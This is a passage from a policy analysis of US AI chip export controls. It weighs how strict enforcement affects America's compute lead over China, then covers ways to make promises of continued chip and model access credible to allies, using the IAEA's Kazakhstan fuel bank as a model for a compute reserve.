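Even if strict controls make China build chips faster, as critics argue, they could still leave America with a larger compute lead than looser controls would. If Chinese production would have lagged under looser controls, America would have had 5 times as much compute as China. Strict enforcement would do no better only if the backlash moved Chinese production all the way from lagging to scaling up. If the backlash moved China halfway, China would have about 13% of America's compute, and the lead would still be nearly 8 times. If Chinese production was going to scale up anyway, strict enforcement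 would raise the lead from 3 times to 5.

On this measure, the worst result of strict enforcement equals the best result of looser controls. Strict enforcement could be the worse choice only if a backlash pushed Chinese output beyond Rhodium's strong case. McGuire's forecast for 2027 suggests even the strong case will be hard to reach, though output could still grow unexpectedly in the three years after that.

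However, the table gives China the same two levels of success under both policies, and the dispute is about how likely each level is. Under strict enforcement, a backlash would make strong production more likely, but stricter controls on chipmaking tools would make it less likely. The MATCH Act, for example, would ban exports to China of ASML's DUV immersion machines, the most advanced ones China can still buy. China's drive for self-reliance is also much older than these measures, so a backlash may change its spending less than the added restrictions change what it can build.

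Rhodium's strict scenario also assumes that enforcement works. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between its two scenarios is more likely, since fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House may keep the US government from committing to either. China would then keep pursuing self-reliance, and Washington would get only part of the benefit of strict enforcement.

Both scenarios cover only refusing chips and withdrawing rented compute, so they can't show what a power to disable chips remotely would add. They also compare only the United States and China, so they leave out what would happen if importers elsewhere changed suppliers.

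### Why equal leads can mean unequal control

America has five times China's compute in two of Rhodium's scenarios, but Washington would have much more control over China's compute in the first. With looser controls and weak Chinese production, China has 20% of America's compute. Strict enforcement would cut that to 6%, so about 14 of the 20 percentage points come from the looser policy, mainly from compute rented through American cloud companies. Those companies could identify the users, set conditions and end the service. With strict enforcement and strong Chinese production, China also has 20%, but most of it would be on Chinese chips that Washington can neither monitor nor cut off. A backlash could therefore greatly weaken compute governance even if it left America's lead unchanged.

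A large lead in compute also doesn't prevent dangerous work that needs only a fixed amount of it. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. Suppose a model able to help design a biological weapon takes 100,000 H100s to train today (an invented figure). At that pace, developers would need 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. By then a modest stockpile or a few smuggled shipments would be enough, even if the United States had 17 times as much compute as China. Old chips can therefore become more dangerous if misused, even as they matter less in the race for the best models.

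The American lead still offers some protection. If American companies develop a dangerous AI capability two years before anyone else, governments have two years to prepare vaccines, repair software or agree on rules. A small uncontrolled stock of chips shortens that time only if its owners can also match those companies' algorithms.

A second chip industry would be a longer-lasting problem for any international agreement to limit or monitor AI training. Today inspectors could use the records of a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and other friendly countries to trace most advanced chips. Once China could make large numbers of good chips without foreign tools, inspectors would also need records from Chinese factories. The checks proposed for American chips would not cover Chinese ones unless Beijing agreed to build those checks in.

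China would have to join any serious agreement anyway, because it has some of the world's leading AI companies. But its refusal would matter more if it exported chips in quantity, because it could then supply every other country that refused to sign. Today those countries would struggle to find enough chips.

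## Promises of continued access

A second chip industry would take years to build, so the United States still has time to give importers less reason to pay for one. It could promise not to cut them off. Clayton and colleagues found that a supplier can gain from such a commitment, but only if buyers believe it.

### Why the promise is hardest to believe in a crisis

Suppose the United States promises a European country continued use of its AI chips and agrees to pay $500 million if it breaks the promise. (The figures are invented.) In a dispute over a digital tax worth $200 million, a president would lose more from a cut-off than it could gain. In a war or a confrontation over territory, the president might value a cut-off at many billions and pay the penalty. The promise would therefore hold only in the smaller dispute, although the importer fears a cut-off most in the larger one. A penalty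 of $50 billion would deter more, but no government is likely to agree to one when it might later have a good reason to cut somebody off.

The promise must also bind people who didn't make it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy erratic, with the White House loosening chip controls while Congress worked to tighten them. Even putting the promise in law may not help much, since the 1978 act that committed the United States to "act reliably" as a nuclear fuel supplier also tightened its export conditions.

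Several terms could make a promise slower or more expensive to break.

| Term | How it helps the importer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A breach damages the supplier's standing with other countries | Trade treaties usually allow exceptions for national security |
| Notice period | The importer has time to move its work | A government may override it in an emergency |
| Court review | A judge can suspend the order or demand reasons | Courts tend to defer to governments on security |
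| Arbitration | Neither side's courts decide | A ruling can take years, and the loser may ignore it |
| Compensation | A cut-off has a price | A government in a serious crisis would pay it |
| Local operation | Local staff can keep a service running | They still need foreign updates and new chips |
| Mutual dependence | The importer can retaliate | Few importers supply anything vital |

Mutual dependence is the only one of these that works without relying on the supplier's goodwill or on courts. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes the American-led Pax Silica alliance as a trade in such dependence, in which allies get American software and AI infrastructure and the United States gets access to their chip factories, critical minerals and advanced production. The law firm Steptoe points out that the EU could answer American pressure by withholding ASML's lithography machines or Nokia's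 telecoms technology. But TSMC already owns many of ASML's machines, so withholding new ones would work slowly. It would also hurt Europe, because TSMC uses the machines to make the chips Europe wants to buy.

### The EU's request for guaranteed access

The United States promised only to try to facilitate AI chip exports to the EU, though the EU thought it already had a guarantee. In the joint trade statement that the European Commission (2025) published that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements like the American ones. The United States said it would "endeavour to facilitate such exports once such requirements are in place." Export Compliance Daily (2025) took this to mean that the chips would have to wait until the EU adopted the requirements.

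In early June 2026 the Commission nevertheless told member states that the statement guaranteed access to advanced chips. It said it would ask Washington to confirm this "without any export restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. The order against Anthropic's models followed about a week later. Roberto Viola went to Washington that month to sign the Pax Silica declaration. Reiners reports that the Commission's main request was guaranteed access to chips and models, and that Viola did not get even an informal promise. The EU did get informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, which was enough for France to drop its objections to joining. Both sides therefore remained free to restrict exports. The declaration is not legally binding, so a guarantee in it would have carried only political weight.

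At its summit in Evian, France, three days after the Anthropic order, the G7 had discussed a narrower idea, which was to give selected "trusted partners" advanced American models that other foreigners could not use. The talks were mainly with Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department had issued the order, and the partners could be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). If France were a trusted partner, a French hospital would presumably qualify automatically. If only companies could be partners, Washington could approve a French bank but not the hospital, and could later drop the bank without offending a whole country. A list of companies would also give allies little more than they had before the order, when Anthropic was already giving Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries.

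Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that President Macron expected progress on broadening access within weeks. By October, American controls on leading models were tighter.

The State Department answered European sovereignty plans on 23 June with *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who designed Pax Silica. Helberg argues that countries building their own chips, data centres and models will spend billions copying last year's technology for markets too small to support it, and that they should specialise within a coalition instead. He cites 5G, where the United States had no large maker of network equipment, so American companies bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on the software and AI that run over it.

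Helberg is probably right that much of the copying would be wasteful. But the United States could buy 5G equipment from several companies in allied countries, whose governments had little power to coerce it. Buyers of AI chips mostly depend on one country, and the essay doesn't promise them continued access. The White House science office had been friendlier in February, telling governments they could own and control AI systems built from American parts. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* points out that the office also didn't say what would happen if Washington withdrew those parts.

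Reiners proposed in October that Washington guarantee Europeans access to American AI, since it needs their help to break China's hold on critical minerals. Events in November gave this some support. The United States wanted to turn its Pax Silica alliance into a broader economic security pact, but EU countries objected to the vague definitions and the risk to their own rule-making, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Washington had said in June that the alliance would grow to 24 countries, Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies* reports. But nine allies joined the United States in signing a supply-chain agreement in San Francisco in mid-November, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026). Washington could offer guaranteed access in exchange for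 more signatures.

### Microsoft's pledge to go to court

Companies can promise continued access even when their government won't. In April 2025 Microsoft pledged that if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, it would fight the order by every legal means, including lawsuits. It offered to write this pledge into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, so that it would bind the American parent company too. If a court still made Microsoft suspend its services, European partners would take over, with the legal right to use copies of its code stored securely in Switzerland.

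According to *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), the clause was legally binding in those contracts a year later. Microsoft had also put its European business under a board made up only of European nationals and agreed on crisis plans with Delos Cloud, which is building a cloud for Germany's public sector and is a subsidiary of the German software company SAP.

An American order could still do a lot of damage. Microsoft has promised to contest an order, but it has not promised to keep its services running while the case goes on. Anthropic shut off its models the same day it received its order, and Microsoft would probably have to act as fast unless a judge quickly blocked the order. Getting a judge to do that could be difficult, because a 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. Microsoft would have to argue that the order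 was unconstitutional or went beyond the department's powers. Its 2025 announcement mentions compensation for customers whose data it discloses in breach of EU law, but none for customers who lose service.

Narrower orders might not trigger the pledge. The sanctions on International Criminal Court officials did not shut down Microsoft's European cloud, though one judge lost her credit cards and her American accounts, according to The Guardian's *Europe is starting to break up with US big tech*. The contract clause also excludes hospitals, cities and the court, because none of them is a national government.

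The backup partners would be exposed to American retaliation too. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* lists financial sanctions and the rule extending American export controls to some foreign-made goods among the tools Washington could use against Europe. A German company running Microsoft's code without permission might lose access to dollars or new American chips. The code would also become less secure every month without updates.

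*Tech’s ‘Sovereignty Washing’ in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South* (Sukumar, 2025) advises scepticism about sovereignty offers from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Still, a lawsuit would force the government to defend its order in public, and Microsoft would lose a lot of European business if it broke its pledge. Microsoft also offers customers the option of running AI models on their own machines with no outside connection. This protects them better than the pledge does, because Microsoft could then withdraw only updates and support.

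### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Countries that import nuclear fuel have a promise of supply backed by a reserve that no supplier controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and keeps it at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan. That would fill the core of one large reactor or, as the IAEA notes, supply three ordinary reloads. At one reload every 12 to 18 months, three reloads would keep a reactor running for three to four and a half years.

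The bank is a last resort. The Arms Control Association (2015) lists four conditions that the IAEA's board set in December 2010:

- something has disrupted the fuel supply to a nuclear power plant
- the state can't get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens its nuclear material to inspection, and is complying with it
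- it has signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of replacing the fuel

According to the IAEA, its director general decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed. A supplier that has quarrelled with the state therefore has no veto. However, the bank holds uranium, not finished fuel, so the state still needs a company to make fuel assemblies that fit its reactor.

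Donors including the United States, the EU, Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gave $150 million to set up and run the bank. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* says the money would last ten years, while NucNet says 20. The last uranium arrived in December 2019, nine years after the board's approval. According to the host plant's account in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, nobody has asked for any of it since.

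The IAEA hoped its fuel bank would deter countries from building their own enrichment plants, Physics Today (2017) reported. No country is known to have given up enrichment because of it. The United Arab Emirates, one of the donors, renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but that was before the IAEA's board approved the bank. Countries do not have to renounce enrichment to use the bank, and the IAEA says the bank does not affect any state's right to produce its own fuel.

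An unused reserve can still reassure people, as insurance does. But three reloads of fuel would mean little to a country with ten reactors, and most customers get more security from having several suppliers. Chip buyers have far fewer alternatives, so a reserve of computing power would have to provide more of their security.

### What a compute reserve could hold

At about $25,000 a chip, the fuel bank's entire budget would buy 6,000 AI chips and leave nothing for a building or electricity. Uranium also keeps for decades, while AI chips go out of date in about four years. A reserve of 10,000 chips would cost $250 million to buy and more than $60 million a year to keep up to date.

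The reserve would make more sense as a working data centre in a neutral country than as chips in a warehouse, which would be of little use to a country with no spare data centre. Its capacity would be rented out in normal times and recalled when a member lost its supply. It could also hold spare parts, software and open-weight models. If ten countries each had a 10,000-chip centre, the reserve could take over the most important tenth of the work, such as hospital and payment systems, from all ten at once.

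The reserve couldn't hold next year's chips or models, and would be too small to train a leading model. A closed model such as Fable 5 would be available only if its maker deposited a copy. Thieves would badly want that copy, and nobody could take it back once a member released it.

The US government would have to approve the reserve's future users before any dispute began, because American export rules still apply to American chips abroad. The chips would also have to run without an operating licence that the government could withhold. In addition, computing power has no equivalent of the IAEA to confirm that an applicant has obeyed the rules.

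### Broad guarantees and listed grounds

A guarantee strong enough to reassure importers could also protect people who misuse the chips. Suppose Washington had unconditionally guaranteed a country's supply, and a company there then resold its chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory. Washington would have to either keep supplying the company or break the guarantee, which would make other importers doubt theirs.

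Consensus Drift therefore calls for an "assurance" instead of a guarantee, under which the United States could still stop supplying a country that became an adversary or used American technology against American national interests. The second exception is too loose to be reassuring, since a future president could apply it to a European fine on an American company. Consensus Drift says it is uncertain how allies would react to the exceptions.

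The fuel bank's conditions suggest a better model, because an outsider can check most of them. An agreement on chips could allow a cut-off if inspectors can't find an agreed share of the chips, if the importer refuses an inspection, or if an independent panel finds that a user is working on a prohibited weapon. It would not allow one over a tax dispute. Importers would know what to avoid, and Washington could still act against smuggling and the worst misuse.

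No list can cover unforeseen dangers, so the supplier would also want an emergency power. The Anthropic order gives a rough test of such a power. Suppose the rules had allowed a 14-day suspension, after which the government had to publish its reasons and win a panel's approval. Washington could have acted just as quickly in June 2026, but it would have had to justify the last five of the 19 days. A compulsory 30-day notice period would have spared customers the whole interruption, but it would also have given attackers a month to use the flaw if it had been as serious as the government feared.

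Another useful rule would make any emergency suspension apply to American users as well, because a president would think harder about an order that also cut off American hospitals. The June order affected American users by accident, which may be one reason the cut-off was so short.

A promise covering only chips that buyers already own would weaken governance least. Washington could agree never to disable lawfully exported chips and still refuse to sell new ones, so it would regain influence as the old chips became outdated. The most credible way to make that promise is to ship chips that nobody can disable, much as the United States stopped buying GPS satellites that could degrade the civilian signal. Where a shutdown mechanism already exists, sharing control of it with other governments would help somewhat. But European officials worry more about losing access to new chips and services,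 and a promise to keep supplying those would restrict the powers Washington actually uses.
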